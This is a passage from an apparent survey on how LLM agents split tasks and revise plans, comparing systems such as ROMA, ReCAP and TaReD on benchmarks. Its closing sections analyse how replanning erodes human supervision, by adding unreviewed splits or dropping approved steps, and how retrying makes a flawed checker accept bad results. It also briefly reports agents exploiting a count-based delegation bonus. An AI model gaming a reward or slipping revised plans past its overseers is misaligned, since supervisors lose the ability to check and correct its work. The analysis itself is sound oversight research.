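*ROMA* (2026) describes a system that decides whether to split a task before attempting it. A model called the Atomizer assesses whether the task is "atomic", meaning that one executor can complete it directly. Atomic tasks go straight to an executor. For other tasks, a planner writes subtasks and records which of them depend on others. Each subtask goes through the same procedure, and independent subtasks can run at the same time. When all the subtasks are finished, a component called the Aggregator checks their results and combines them into a single answer for the parent task.

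The Atomizer follows written criteria. In a version of its instructions for long-form writing, a task is atomic only if it meets all of these conditions:

- it has a single result
- one type of executor, such as one for searching or one for writing, can produce that result in one pass
- no part of the work has to wait for another part
- it doesn't require several outputs or formats
- it involves no outside actions such as purchases, tests or software releases

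Under these criteria, the invoice repair would go straight to the planner because it requires tests and a release, so the agent would write at least the top level of its plan before changing anything. Comparing two copies of an invoice would go to an executor. The judgement also takes little time. On writing tasks, the Atomizer took an average of 3.6 of the 44.7 seconds needed per chapter and wrote about 130 tokens, although it read nearly 18,000.

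The main experiments measured how well ROMA answered questions using web searches. SEAL-0 contains 111 questions for which search results conflict, FRAMES has 824 questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia pages, and SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions. ROMA used the model GLM-4.6. The table compares it with GLM-4.6 using search without ROMA, and with Kimi-Researcher, an agent trained specifically for research.

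| Benchmark | GLM-4.6 with search | Kimi-Researcher | ROMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL-0 | 14.5% | 36.0% | 45.9% |
| FRAMES | 71.2% | 78.8% | 82.3% |
| SimpleQA | 91.9% | 93.6% | 93.9% |

ROMA beat its own base model by 31.4 points on SEAL-0, 11.1 on FRAMES and only 2 on SimpleQA, where most questions need no splitting. Its lead over Kimi-Researcher on SEAL-0 was about 11 questions. ROMA also got its search results through a separate model, GPT-5 mini, which may explain part of its success. The experiments show that the whole system works well, but they didn't compare the Atomizer with an agent that tries a subtask first, so they don't show that judging in advance is better.

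The Atomizer can split a simple task, which creates unnecessary work, or wrongly treat a hard task as atomic. In the second case, the basic procedure passes the executor's result to the level above whether or not it is good, whereas ADaPT would split the task if the executor reported a failure. An agent could easily use both rules, with an Atomizer to split tasks that obviously need a plan and decompose-on-failure for hard tasks it wrongly treats as atomic. *ROMA* lists replanning for failed parts of the tree as future work.

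### Revising the parent's list after each child

ROMA and ADaPT leave a list of subtasks unchanged while the agent works through it. ReCAP, the system by Zhang and colleagues, revises the list after every item. The model first writes a complete ordered list of subtasks but commits only to the first. If that subtask is an action the environment can carry out directly, the agent performs it. Otherwise, the model splits it into another list of subtasks and works through that list in the same way. After each action or completed subtask, the software shows the model the parent task's remaining list and latest reasoning again, and the model revises the list based on what has happened.

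ReCAP therefore applies adaptive replanning at every level of the task tree, whereas ADaPT only adds new levels. In the invoice example, ReCAP could drop the remaining billing steps after the search returns nothing, even though the search itself succeeded.

All levels share one conversation with the model, and the software keeps only the most recent exchanges, typically 64. It repeats the parent's list each time a child finishes, so the higher-level plan remains visible after the exchange that produced it is deleted. If the model proposes an action that isn't possible, the software adds hints about why and tells the model to repair its remaining list. If a list runs out, the model must confirm that the task is complete or add more subtasks.

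This helped in one kitchen task, where the agent needed to cut an onion but a lettuce was already on the cutting board. The ReAct agent repeatedly put the onion on top of the lettuce and took it off again. ReCAP's agent noticed the repetition when it returned to the parent's list, moved the lettuce to an empty table and then cut the onion.

The next table shows the success rates when each agent attempted each task once. The results in the first four rows are with GPT-4o, and those in the last row are with GPT-4.1.

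| Environment | Actions needed | ReAct | ReCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (checking factual claims) | 1–10 | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| ALFWorld | 4–25 | 84% | 91% |
| Robotouille, synchronous | 10–57 | 38% | 70% |
| Robotouille, asynchronous | 21–82 | 24% | 53% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 5–257 | 39.6% | 44.8% |

ReCAP made no difference on the shortest tasks but greatly improved results on the kitchen tasks. The gain in software repair was much smaller, even though some repairs took over 200 actions, so task length alone doesn't determine how much the method helps. ReCAP also worked with other models, raising the success rates of five models by 23 to 30 points each on three of the synchronous recipes.

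Zhang and colleagues varied how many levels deep ReCAP could split a task, using a cheeseburger recipe that takes at least 23 actions. ReCAP succeeded in 80% of runs with no added depth limit, 70% with five levels, 60% with four, 10% with three and none with two. It needs more levels than ADaPT because its leaves are single actions, while ADaPT's leaves are attempts of up to 20 actions. When the model returned to a parent task and saw only the names of subtasks, without the reasoning behind them, success fell to 55%. Seeing the reasons for a plan seems to help the model revise it.

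The repeated revisions are expensive. Running the 134 ALFWorld tasks cost $118.40 with ReCAP and $37.89 with ReAct, and ReCAP scored 7 percentage points higher. ReCAP also has no outside check on its decisions. The same model writes the list, acts on it and decides whether it is complete, so if it misreads a result, it can replace a good plan with a bad one.

### Training a model to delegate

ADaPT, ROMA and ReCAP all add a procedure to an existing model. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to decide when to split a task. The agent works by writing and running Python code, and it can call a function to start a copy of itself with a goal it chooses. The copy works in a fresh context, can start further copies, and returns its result to the agent that called it. An agent can start several copies at once or wait for one result before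 deciding on the next goal. It can delegate at the start, partway through a task, or not at all.

Reinforcement learning then rewards every copy in the tree. For an agent with the task X, the reward is

R = s(X) + λ × (average success of the agents it started)

Here s(X), which ranges from 0 to 1, measures the agent's own success, and λ sets the size of the bonus for successful delegation. If λ is 0.4, an agent that completes its own task and starts four other agents, two of which succeed, receives 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2. An agent that starts no others receives no bonus.

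Using the average is important because it keeps the bonus from ever exceeding λ. Gandhi and colleagues also tested a bonus for the number of successful children, under which ten trivial subtasks could earn far more than the original task. The model learned to start many needless copies on easy subtasks, training steps grew longer, and eventually the success rate collapsed. In two of the three main experiments, the researchers set λ to zero because the models already delegated enough without a bonus.

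Each experiment compared a trained agent that could delegate with a trained agent that could not. TextCraft-Synth is a harder version of TextCraft with invented items. DeepDive has research questions that require a chain of web searches, and Oolong-Real has questions about very long transcripts of a role-playing game. Oolong-Real gives partial credit, so its figures are average scores, while the figures for the other two are success rates.

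| Benchmark | Without delegation | With delegation | Time with delegation compared with time without |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft-Synth, hard tasks | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.4 times as long |
| DeepDive | 0.24 | 0.40 | 18 times as long |
| Oolong-Real | 0.203 | 0.320 | 14 times as long |

The times for the first two benchmarks cover only tasks that both agents solved, and the times for Oolong-Real cover only tasks on which both earned some credit. The crafting result is especially strong because the agent trained only on medium tasks, with four to six levels of ingredients, and the way of dividing tasks it learned still worked on hard tasks, with seven to nine levels.

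The differences in time come largely from how subtasks depend on each other. In TextCraft-Synth, the agent could often make several ingredients at once, and 84% of its delegated subtasks ran in parallel, compared with only 1.6% in DeepDive. One DeepDive question describes the last ruler of a Southeast Asian state, mentions a legend about his predecessor and asks when a film of the legend came out. The agent has to identify the ruler, then the legend, before it can search for the film. Delegation still improved accuracy on such questions, presumably because each copy could concentrate on one step, but it didn't save time. On Oolong-Real, the agent without delegation was fast mainly because it searched the transcripts for keywords instead of reading them in full.

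The agents also learned to delegate to different depths on different tasks. On Oolong-Real, nearly all successful runs had a single layer of copies, each reading one part of the transcript. On DeepDive, the average maximum depth was 2.9 for questions that both agents solved and 4 for those that only the delegating agent solved.

Training doesn't remove the need to judge whether a subtask has succeeded. In TextCraft-Synth, the software could check each crafted item exactly. When Gandhi and colleagues replaced these separate checks with the result of the whole task, success on medium tasks fell from 0.89 to 0.79. In the other two environments, GPT-5 mini judged the subtasks, so its mistakes affected what the agent learned. A company training an agent to repair software would face the same difficulty with subtasks such as "find the cause", where a plausible wrong answer can be mistaken for a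 correct one. The experiments also trained a separate agent for each environment, mostly on subtasks that resembled smaller versions of the main task. In the invoice repair, by contrast, finding the cause and testing the repair are quite different kinds of work.

### Matching subtasks to the available tools

A planner may also write a subtask that no available tool can carry out. This becomes more likely with more tools, because the planner can't easily process hundreds of tool descriptions. TaReD, the system Mao and colleagues published in October 2026, organises the tools into a tree. The upper levels describe broad abilities, such as shopping, the lower levels describe narrower ones, such as managing a shopping cart, and the leaves are the tools. Developers build this tree before the agent starts any task, and the agent explores only the branches it needs.

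For each task, the agent first reads enough of the tool tree to see which abilities are relevant. If they can't support the task, it reports this without attempting it. If a short sequence of tool calls is enough, the agent only then reads the detailed instructions for each tool and makes the calls. Otherwise, it splits the task into at least two subtasks that correspond to abilities in the tool tree, and records which results each subtask needs from earlier ones. If a subtask fails or its result is uncertain, control returns to the parent, which can repair the list of subtasks or write a new one.

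For the invoice repair, the tool tree might have separate branches for the billing, mail and order services, each with one group of tools for reading logs and another for changing code. A planner given this structure could separate the investigation from the repair in the same way. If the agent had no tool for changing the mail service, it could discover this before starting the repair.

On the hardest set of AppWorld tasks, TaReD completed 69.3%, compared with 51.3% for ReAct, 46.7% for ADaPT and 29.3% for the fixed plan. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios, each with several variants of the same task. TaReD completed every variant in 48% of the scenarios, while ReAct did so in 26% and ADaPT in 22%.

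The three baselines had a handicap, because a model selected a limited set of tools for them before each run. On 12% of the tasks, Mao and colleagues found strong evidence that this selection had left out a tool the agent needed. They therefore also tested TaReD's method of splitting tasks with other ways of presenting the tools:

| Tools available to TaReD | Tasks completed | Scenarios with every variant completed |
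|---|---|---|
| A fixed selection, as for the baselines | 51.3% | 32% |
| Short descriptions of all 457 tools | 52.0% | 22% |
| A selection that could grow during the run | 58.7% | 42% |
| The tool tree | 69.3% | 48% |

With the same fixed selection of tools, TaReD and ReAct completed the same number of tasks. TaReD's method of splitting tasks made it somewhat more consistent across variants, but the 18-point gain in completed tasks came from letting the agent find tools as it worked. Letting the selection of tools grow added 7 points even without a tree. The planner did best when it could look up what was possible before deciding how to divide the work, although each lookup can require extra model calls and add to the running time.

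## Fixed and revised plans compared on the same tasks

In most of the experiments described so far, agents that replanned did better than agents that didn't, but the agents often differed in other ways. Erdogan and colleagues, for example, gave their replanning planner extra training. When both kinds of agent use the same model on the same tasks, how much replanning helps depends on the task and the model, and sometimes it makes results worse.

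### What a fair comparison needs

In a fair comparison, both agents have the same model, tools, budget and number of attempts. An agent that solves a task 40% of the time will solve it at least once in three independent attempts 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³), so a method that includes retries can score much higher without planning any better. The budget should cover model calls as well as actions, because a replanner calls the model between steps even when it leaves the plan unchanged.

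The executors should also have the same instructions. An executor that is allowed to depart from its subtask can adapt to what it finds, even if the list of steps is fixed. If only the fixed-plan agent has this freedom, the comparison understates the benefit of replanning.

### Four planning modes on the same tasks

Oota and colleagues met most of these conditions. They ran three models on every task in four benchmarks, using four planning modes. The predefined mode uses a fixed list, while the sequential mode uses a list that a replanner can revise. The hierarchical mode uses a task tree. The search mode tries up to four competing plans, each from a fresh start, and a model picks the best attempt.

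The benchmarks were ALFWorld (134 household tasks), WebArena (204 web tasks), SWE-bench Verified (500 software repairs) and Mind2Web (1,341 tasks on websites for travel, shopping and other services). The table shows success rates averaged over repeated runs, usually three.

| Benchmark | Model | Predefined | Sequential | Hierarchical | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 55.6% | 63.3% | 84.0% | 91.8% |
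| | Qwen3.6 | 55.0% | 66.2% | 71.4% | 79.6% |
| | Gemma 4 | 51.5% | 55.0% | 60.0% | 49.5% |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 37.2% | 38.9% | 53.7% | 58.0% |
| | Qwen3.6 | 36.4% | 31.5% | 39.5% | 57.7% |
| | Gemma 4 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.8% | 30.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4 | 37.2% | 39.5% | 44.2% | 40.0% |
| | Qwen3.6 | 30.3% | 23.9% | 33.0% | 29.6% |
| | Gemma 4 | 24.7% | 17.0% | 29.0% | 21.1% |
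| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 4.8% | 5.3% | 4.1% | 5.7% |
| | Qwen3.6 | 3.6% | 3.2% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| | Gemma 4 | 14.7% | 11.4% | 8.3% | 8.6% |

The comparison between the predefined and sequential modes is the closest test of replanning. On ALFWorld, replanning raised success for all three models, by 7.7, 11.2 and 3.5 points. On SWE-bench Verified, it raised success by 2.3 points with DeepSeek-V4 but lowered it by 6.4 with Qwen3.6 and 7.7 with Gemma 4. On WebArena, the effect ranged from a gain of 7.4 points with Gemma 4 to a loss of 4.9 with Qwen3.6. Overall, replanning did better in seven of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, with an average gain of only about one point.

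ALFWorld is the kind of environment where replanning should help, because the agent doesn't know where anything is at the start.

The software results are harder to interpret because the agents could read and edit code but couldn't run tests. They had no direct way to find out whether an edit worked, so the replanner had little new evidence to use. The agents also rarely finished their fixed plans. In the one set of runs for which Oota and colleagues report plan completion, DeepSeek-V4 completed an average of 1.4 of its 4.8 planned steps and finished the whole plan in 1% of cases. Its average success rate with fixed plans was 37.2%, so nearly all its successful repairs must have come from unfinished plans. The benchmark is therefore a poor test of whether following a fixed plan to the end works better than revising it.

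The instructions also differed between modes. In the published prompts for ALFWorld and SWE-bench, executors in the other three modes could ignore a subtask that didn't fit, but the sequential executor had no such permission. The researchers allowed up to eight subtasks in a fixed plan but asked for two to five in a sequential one. Both differences could have held the replanning agent back, so the results don't isolate the effect of replanning.

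Agents with a flat plan, fixed or revised, didn't always do better than agents with no plan. On WebArena, DeepSeek-V4 solved 45.5% of the tasks as a plain ReAct agent, more than it solved in either the predefined or the sequential mode.

### Trees and repeated attempts

The search mode had the highest success rate in six of the 12 combinations, hierarchical in five, predefined in one and sequential in none. The hierarchical mode did worst of all the modes on Mind2Web, but on the other three benchmarks it beat both kinds of flat list with every model.

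Hierarchical planning combines features of fixed and revised plans. The agent writes its main subgoals before it acts but fills in the details later, when it can use the results of earlier subgoals. This generally takes more model calls and generated text than a flat list, but the extra computation probably doesn't fully explain the method's success. On ALFWorld with DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6, search solved more tasks than hierarchical planning and used less text.

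Search has a different advantage in that it tries an average of 3.35 plans per task and keeps the best attempt. To measure the effect of the extra attempts, Oota and colleagues ran a ReAct agent three times on each task and had the same kind of judge pick one attempt.

| Benchmark | Model | ReAct, one attempt | ReAct, best of three according to the judge | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 44.0% | 52.6% | 91.8% |
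| | Qwen3.6 | 53.5% | 66.4% | 79.6% |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 45.5% | 45.2% | 58.0% |
| | Qwen3.6 | 33.2% | 38.6% | 57.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4 | 38.4% | 41.0% | 40.0% |
| | Qwen3.6 | 17.9% | 30.4% | 29.6% |

Extra attempts explain only part of search's lead over ReAct on ALFWorld and WebArena, but all of it on software repairs. Search also needs an environment that the agent can reset, such as a simulator or a copy of a code repository. Some actions in real work, such as sending an invoice, can't be undone.

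Different modes solved different tasks, but retrying a single mode gained about as much as choosing the best mode for each task. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 solved 44.2% of tasks with the hierarchical mode alone. A perfect choice of mode for every task would have raised this to 55.2%, but that figure counts a task as solved if any of the four modes succeeded, which amounts to at least four attempts. When Oota and colleagues ran the hierarchical mode three times and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded, the rate was 53.8%. Across the ten combinations with this retry control, the difference between perfect choice and retries ranged from −2.5 to +2.7 points.

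The models were also poor at choosing a mode. Their choices led to lower success than the best single mode in 11 of the 12 combinations. In the ten combinations the researchers tested further, the models' choices were not reliably better than the same choices shuffled randomly among the tasks. Showing the models examples of which mode had worked on other tasks usually helped, by up to 15.6 points on ALFWorld but much less elsewhere. For now, choosing one good mode for each environment looks more promising than letting the model choose for each task.

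### When the executor doesn't follow the plan

In all four modes, program code controls how the agent works through its plan. Oota and colleagues also gave plans to a ReAct executor as text only, and automatically checked whether its actions matched every checkable step in order. Extra actions between steps didn't count against it. The table gives the range across the three models.

| Benchmark | All plans | Plans of 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
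|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 21.5–27.4% | 36.5–49.6% | 4.8–21.4% | 0–1.2% |
| Mind2Web | 28.2–44.6% | 24.8–39.2% | 13.4–31.2% | 8.6–12.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12.1–25.4% | 13.3–25.6% | 4.1–15.5% | 5.6–21.2% |
| WebArena | 42.2–67.9% | 59.1–68.7% | 39.7–64.1% | 18.4–52.3% |

Outside WebArena, the agents followed their plans in fewer than half of the runs. Every model on every benchmark was less likely to follow a plan of six or seven steps than one of four or five. Some of this decline occurs because one missed step fails the check. An agent that follows each step 80% of the time would follow 41% of four-step plans but only 17% of eight-step plans. On ALFWorld the decline is steeper than this, perhaps because the plan loses influence as the run goes on or because the agent reaches its limit of 24 actions.

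Leaving the plan isn't always a mistake. In each set of ALFWorld runs, DeepSeek-V4 labelled at least 107 of its 134 plans as sequential, meaning that revisions were expected, but the automatic check still used the original steps. Even people found it hard to judge whether an agent had followed its plan. Two annotators reviewed 100 ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The automatic check agreed with each of them about as well, at 0.31 and 0.34, so the percentages in the table are rough estimates.

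Adding the plan as text also had little effect, changing success by between −2.4 and +4.4 points compared with ReAct alone. Liu and colleagues found that coding agents complied with their instructed plans 13% less on the harder SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified. Agents that followed the standard plan solved more issues, but agents did worse with a poor plan than with no plan. Plan quality would therefore matter more if plans were enforced more strictly.

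When program code enforces the plan, the completion rate still depends on how steps are counted after the plan changes. On ALFWorld, agents in the sequential mode completed every step of their plans in 100% of runs, compared with 54% to 73% for fixed plans. Oota and colleagues had the model that judged adherence use the revised plan whenever the agent had replanned. They adapted this approach from *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), an evaluation framework that gives full marks for following a revised plan exactly. If the completion figures follow the same rule, a step that the replanner deletes doesn't count as missed. This would explain why the average number of completed steps equals the average number of planned steps for all three models. The same agents solved only 55% to 66% of the tasks, so completing a plan is a poor sign that the agent has achieved the goal.

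The initial plans were also a poor guide to success. A model scored ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 based only on the goal, the tools and the plan. DeepSeek-V4's sequential plans scored higher on average than its search plans (2.84 against 2.53) but led to far fewer successes. For individual tasks, the correlation between score and success never exceeded 0.18. Most average scores were close to the maximum, which limits how strong the correlation could be. A person who knows the system might also notice problems that the scoring model missed.

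### Replanning only when a tool fails

An agent can write a full plan and reconsider it only if something goes wrong. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with choosing one tool call at a time. The agents answered about 3,000 questions using structured databases or Wikipedia. Both kinds of agent had the same models, tools and examples, with a limit of 30 tool calls and eight retries after failures.

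One example question is whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. The agent needs four calls: look up Google, look up Instagram, find Instagram's parent company, and compare the employee counts. Otani and colleagues define a plan's depth as its longest chain of dependent calls, which is three here. Its breadth is the total number of calls divided by the depth, or 4/3.

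Across four models and five datasets, full up-front planning and step-by-step planning were within four percentage points of each other in accuracy in 17 of the 20 combinations. Gemini 3 Flash scored 15.4 and 17.2 points higher with full plans on two datasets, while Qwen3 scored 9.8 points higher step by step on one. The step-by-step agents read 1.3 to 4.7 times as much text as the full-plan agents. Deeper and broader questions were harder for both kinds of agent, usually to a similar degree.

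Placeholders may help explain the result for depth. A deep plan contains many steps that depend on earlier results, but an agent can plan these steps in advance by using placeholders for those results. For example, whichever company owns Instagram, the next step is to compare its number of employees with Google's, so the agent gains little by waiting to plan that step.

Planning one step at a time also led some models to keep making exactly the same call after a failed search. On the combined HotpotQA questions, Gemini 3 Flash repeated a call in 45.5% of cases when it worked step by step, but in only 5.9% with a full plan. When the search tool returned just one document instead of ten, these rates rose to 66.9% and 13.9%. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to rewrite the whole remaining plan encourages the model to try a different approach.

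The agent could replan after a failure, so these full plans were not fixed. The study therefore shows that an agent needn't reconsider its plan after every step, but not that it can do without replanning. It also helped that the study counted a call as failed if it returned no valid result. Under that rule, the empty search for duplicate invoices in the billing database would lead to a new plan, but a plausible wrong result would not.

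### Evidence for planning step by step

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) reports a much larger advantage for planning one step at a time. On the same 300 samples, each of the 12 models planned correctly more often step by step than when it had to write the whole plan without feedback. The average difference was 34 percentage points (95% confidence interval 23 to 45).

This doesn't necessarily contradict Otani and colleagues' results. The benchmark measures whether plans are correct, and a full plan has more places to go wrong than a single next step. An agent that replans after a failure can still complete the task despite an error in its first plan, provided the error makes a tool call fail.

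Direct evidence from web agents is weaker. Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, ran two agents based on GPT-4o mini on all 812 WebArena tasks. One chose each action from the current page. The other first wrote a full plan and saw it again at every step, but didn't have to follow it. They report overall success rates of 38.41% for the step-by-step agent and 36.29% for the full-plan agent. But neither agent's success rate exceeds 13% for any type of website in their breakdown. An overall rate can't be higher than the highest category rate, so the study can't establish which agent was more successful.

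Their comparison with human behaviour is more informative, if the same problem doesn't affect it. Shahnovsky and Dror completed 794 of the tasks themselves and recorded each step. The step-by-step agent carried out 82% of the human steps, and the full-plan agent carried out 58%. The full-plan agent also took more steps on average, 20 compared with 15 for the step-by-step agent. The humans needed about eight.

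One task was to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport. The planner, which was given only the starting page, left out the step of selecting walking directions. A person on the directions page would notice that the map wasn't set to walking and change it. Without that step, the travel time would be wrong even if every planned click worked.

### Constraints that appear during the task

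An agent may also learn partway through that its plan isn't acceptable. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models revise their plans in this situation, using 307 household tasks. In the main version, tasks had an average of about 20 hidden constraints from the available tools and 22 from the user's preferences. The model learned about a constraint only when it proposed a plan that broke it. For example, if it suggested ironing a wrinkled suit, it might learn that there was no iron in the house or that the user was worried about very hot tools.

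GPT-5, the best of the ten models in the paper, produced an acceptable plan for 67.75% of the tasks. GPT-5 mini reached 61.89%, and the other eight scored between 14% and 43%. GPT-5 is now well behind the leading models, so its score is a poor measure of what current agents can do.

The benchmark has no fixed-plan agent for comparison, but runs averaged between 4.5 and 6.4 turns, which suggests that first drafts rarely passed. An agent that couldn't revise its plan would probably do very badly.

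Many revised plans met the constraints but no longer accomplished the task well. In 91% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a plan that satisfied every constraint, but only 35% of its plans also passed the checks for feasibility, physical plausibility, effectiveness and safety. Reminding models of every constraint they had discovered helped them satisfy the constraints, but it raised overall accuracy by less than three points for three of the four models tested.

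The researchers also told models which quality checks their plans had failed and let them try again. Accuracy rose by around 10 points, but the share of plans that satisfied all the constraints fell by about 20 points for two proprietary models and 40 for two open ones. The models apparently fixed the latest problem by breaking requirements they had already met. Language models judged the plans and no agent carried them out, so the results may not match performance in a real house. Still, they show that a replanner needs to check every new plan against all the requirements.

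### Which tasks favour which plan

The best predictor of an advantage for replanning is probably whether early results change which steps should come next. A long chain of dependent steps doesn't by itself favor replanning, because a fixed plan can use placeholders to pass results between steps. The ALFWorld results support this explanation, as do the gains Erdogan and colleagues found on tasks where some content appeared only during the run. The evidence is moderately strong. All three models benefited on ALFWorld, but none of these studies measured how much each task's right steps depended on early observations.

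Making a full plan and replanning after failures is a good choice when the procedure is familiar and the tools clearly report failure. The evidence is fairly strong for questions about structured data, because the result held for most combinations of model and dataset. It is much less certain to be a good choice for tasks where the agent can be following a wrong approach even though its tool calls succeed.

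Replanning should also help less when the agent gets little feedback on its work. The losses on SWE-bench Verified are consistent with this, but they are weak evidence because of the unfinished plans and the differences in instructions. Task length alone is little help in deciding whether to revise the plan. On longer ALFWorld tasks, hierarchical planning and search held up better than ReAct with or without a written plan, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of revision from those of structure and extra attempts.

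Changing the model can reverse the result even on the same benchmark, as it did on WebArena, so developers need to test both approaches with the model they intend to use. A single task may also need both. In the invoice repair, the agent needs to revise its plan often while searching for the cause, because each finding changes where to look next. Testing and releasing the repair follow a familiar procedure, and a failed test is a clear signal to stop and replan.

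## What a supervisor can check when the task tree is rebuilt

A supervisor who checks an agent's work by subtask assumes that the agent will complete the root task correctly if every split in the task tree is sound and the agent carries out every leaf correctly. Adaptive replanning makes both conditions harder to check, mainly because it creates new splits after the supervisor has reviewed the plan. A fixed plan avoids this problem, but it gives the supervisor little control if the agent doesn't follow it.

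### From sound splits to a finished task

A split is sound if completing its subtasks, in the planned order and with the planned connections between them, is enough to complete the parent task. If every split is sound, completing the leaves correctly completes the tasks directly above them, and so on up to the root. When subtasks are joined by OR, only one of them needs to succeed.

The task tree in the invoice example has three splits and five leaves, so the supervisor has eight things to check. The split under "repair the cause" is flawed. Its last leaf is to check whether the other known duplicates follow the same pattern, and the agent can complete it by finding that some don't. The agent would then have finished every leaf while some customers still received two invoices. The supervisor could fix the split by adding a subtask for repairing any other cause the agent finds.

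The criterion for the parent task also has to rule out unwanted side effects. An agent that books a table at every restaurant the guests mentioned does get the group a table, so the split is unsound only if the criterion forbids needless bookings. Criteria for leaf tasks also have to rule out side effects. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a verifier for agents that operate ordinary applications. It checks that the agent has reached its target and left certain protected facts unchanged. To do this, it reads the applications' current state instead of relying on the agent's record of its plan, which can show every step as complete when the application shows otherwise.

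A plan with an unsound split may still succeed, for example because the executor notices the gap and fills it. A supervisor who finds such a flaw can therefore conclude only that success is not guaranteed.

### When a supervisor can check each premise

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, distinguishes four kinds of oversight by when they occur. Developers set limits before they delegate a task, draft plans with the agent, watch it work, and review the results afterwards. A supervisor can naturally check the tree's splits while drafting the plan, but can't check the results of its leaves until the agent has carried them out. How much the supervisor can check at each stage depends on the agent.

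| Approach | When the splits are open to checking | When the leaves are open to checking |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | Before the first action | After each step, or after the run |
| Revised plan | Before the first action for the draft, between steps for every later version | After each step, or after the run |
| Split only after failure | After a failed attempt, or never if the first attempt succeeds | After each attempt |
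| No written plan | Never, because the agent records no splits | Only as single actions and a final result |

A supervisor can sometimes judge a plan better after it has been rebuilt than at the start. When reviewing the original five billing steps, the supervisor doesn't yet know which service is at fault. By the time the tree is rebuilt, the supervisor can read the mail service's log and judge much more reliably whether the proposed repair addresses the cause. The drawback is that an agent is waiting for an answer during this later check.

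Many supervisors won't be available when the task tree is rebuilt. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that close monitoring during a run defeats the purpose of delegating the task, while looser monitoring misses failures that emerge only from many actions taken together. It recommends concentrating supervision before the run, when people set the task and its limits, and after it, when they inspect the results. This suits a fixed plan well, but an agent that replans makes its most important decisions about how to divide the task during the run, when this approach provides the least supervision.

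### Approvals that a revision undoes

A revision adds splits that nobody has checked, and it can also remove subtasks that the supervisor approved. Removals are easier to overlook. Suppose the supervisor has approved four steps: attach an identifier to each message, test the change with a late confirmation, release it, and watch for new duplicates. If the agent drops the test, the supervisor has still approved each remaining step, but not the new plan as a whole. The supervisor judged that the four steps together were enough, and hasn't judged whether the remaining three are.

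New steps may also be harder to judge than the old ones, since revised plans tend to look less like plans people would write. But if the agent rewrites only the leaves of the task tree under "repair the cause", and that subtask keeps its original criterion, the supervisor doesn't have to recheck the split above it or the branch for finding the cause. This no longer holds if a new leaf interferes with another branch, for example by deleting logs the agent needs to find the cause.

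### How much there is to read

A supervisor checking a fixed ten-step plan reads ten steps. If the agent rewrites the rest of the plan after every step, a supervisor who reads each version in full reads all 55 steps the agent writes (10 + 9 + ... + 1). Reading only the changes can save time. The later versions contain 45 of those steps, so the saving depends on how many of the 45 are new.

| What the supervisor reads | Steps after the first draft | Total |
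|---|---|---|
| A fixed plan | 0 | 10 |
| Every version in full | 45 | 55 |
| New steps only, if 10% change each time | 4.5 | 14.5 |
| New steps only, if 65% change each time | About 29 | About 39 |

The 10% and 65% rates are assumptions. They are close to the shares of changed actions that Tewari reports for repair and replanning in one set of classical planning problems, but nobody has measured them for successive revisions by a language model. The calculation also assumes that each new step replaces exactly one old step.

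To notice removals, the supervisor also has to read the deleted steps, which doubles the number of changes to 9 at the lower rate and about 59 at the higher one. At the higher rate, reading the changes takes more work than reading every version in full. The workload also grows roughly with the square of the plan's length. A 30-step plan would have about 44 new steps to read at the lower rate and 283 at the higher one, not counting deleted steps.

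Even these figures understate the work, because after each revision the supervisor has to judge again whether the remaining steps are enough. A ten-step plan can require nine more of these judgements after the first. A short list of revisions doesn't make them much easier, because a step like "release the change" can keep the same wording but have a different target.

Grouping steps into branches reduces how much the supervisor has to read. If the ten steps form two branches of five, and each revision affects only the branch in progress, a supervisor who reads every version in full reads 15 steps per branch, or 30 in total, compared with 55 for the flat list.

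### Retrying until a checker accepts

Developers can reduce the reading by having a program or another model check the leaves. The agent then tries again whenever the checker rejects a result. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts 2% of bad results, and its mistakes are independent. If an agent makes 20 bad attempts, the chance that the checker accepts at least one of them is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

The agent stops as soon as a result passes, so retrying selects for bad results that the checker misses, even though the checker is as accurate on the last attempt as on the first.

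More attempts also produce more correct results, so whether retrying is worthwhile depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose that for half of an agent's subtasks, each attempt has a 50% chance of success, and that the agent can't do the other half at all. Suppose also that the checker accepts every correct result and 2% of the incorrect ones.

| Attempts allowed | Subtasks with a correct result accepted | Subtasks with a wrong result accepted |
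|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 48% | 5.8% |
| 20 | 49% | 17.6% |

The first few retries nearly double the number of correct results. After that, most of the remaining subtasks are impossible, so further attempts produce almost nothing except false acceptances. A result that first passes on the sixth attempt is more likely to be wrong than right. An accepted result looks the same whether it passed on the first attempt or the twentieth, so a supervisor should be able to see how many attempts the checker rejected.

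Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in short programming problems. Models generated solutions until one passed a limited set of tests, and the researchers then checked that solution against a much larger set. Weaker models produced more solutions that passed the limited tests but failed the larger set. No number of retries could fix this, so some weak models would never match a single attempt by a stronger one. When a wrong solution carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some models it was zero. The models are old by now, and better models produce fewer wrong solutions, but any that pass an imperfect checker are still accepted when it is the only filter.

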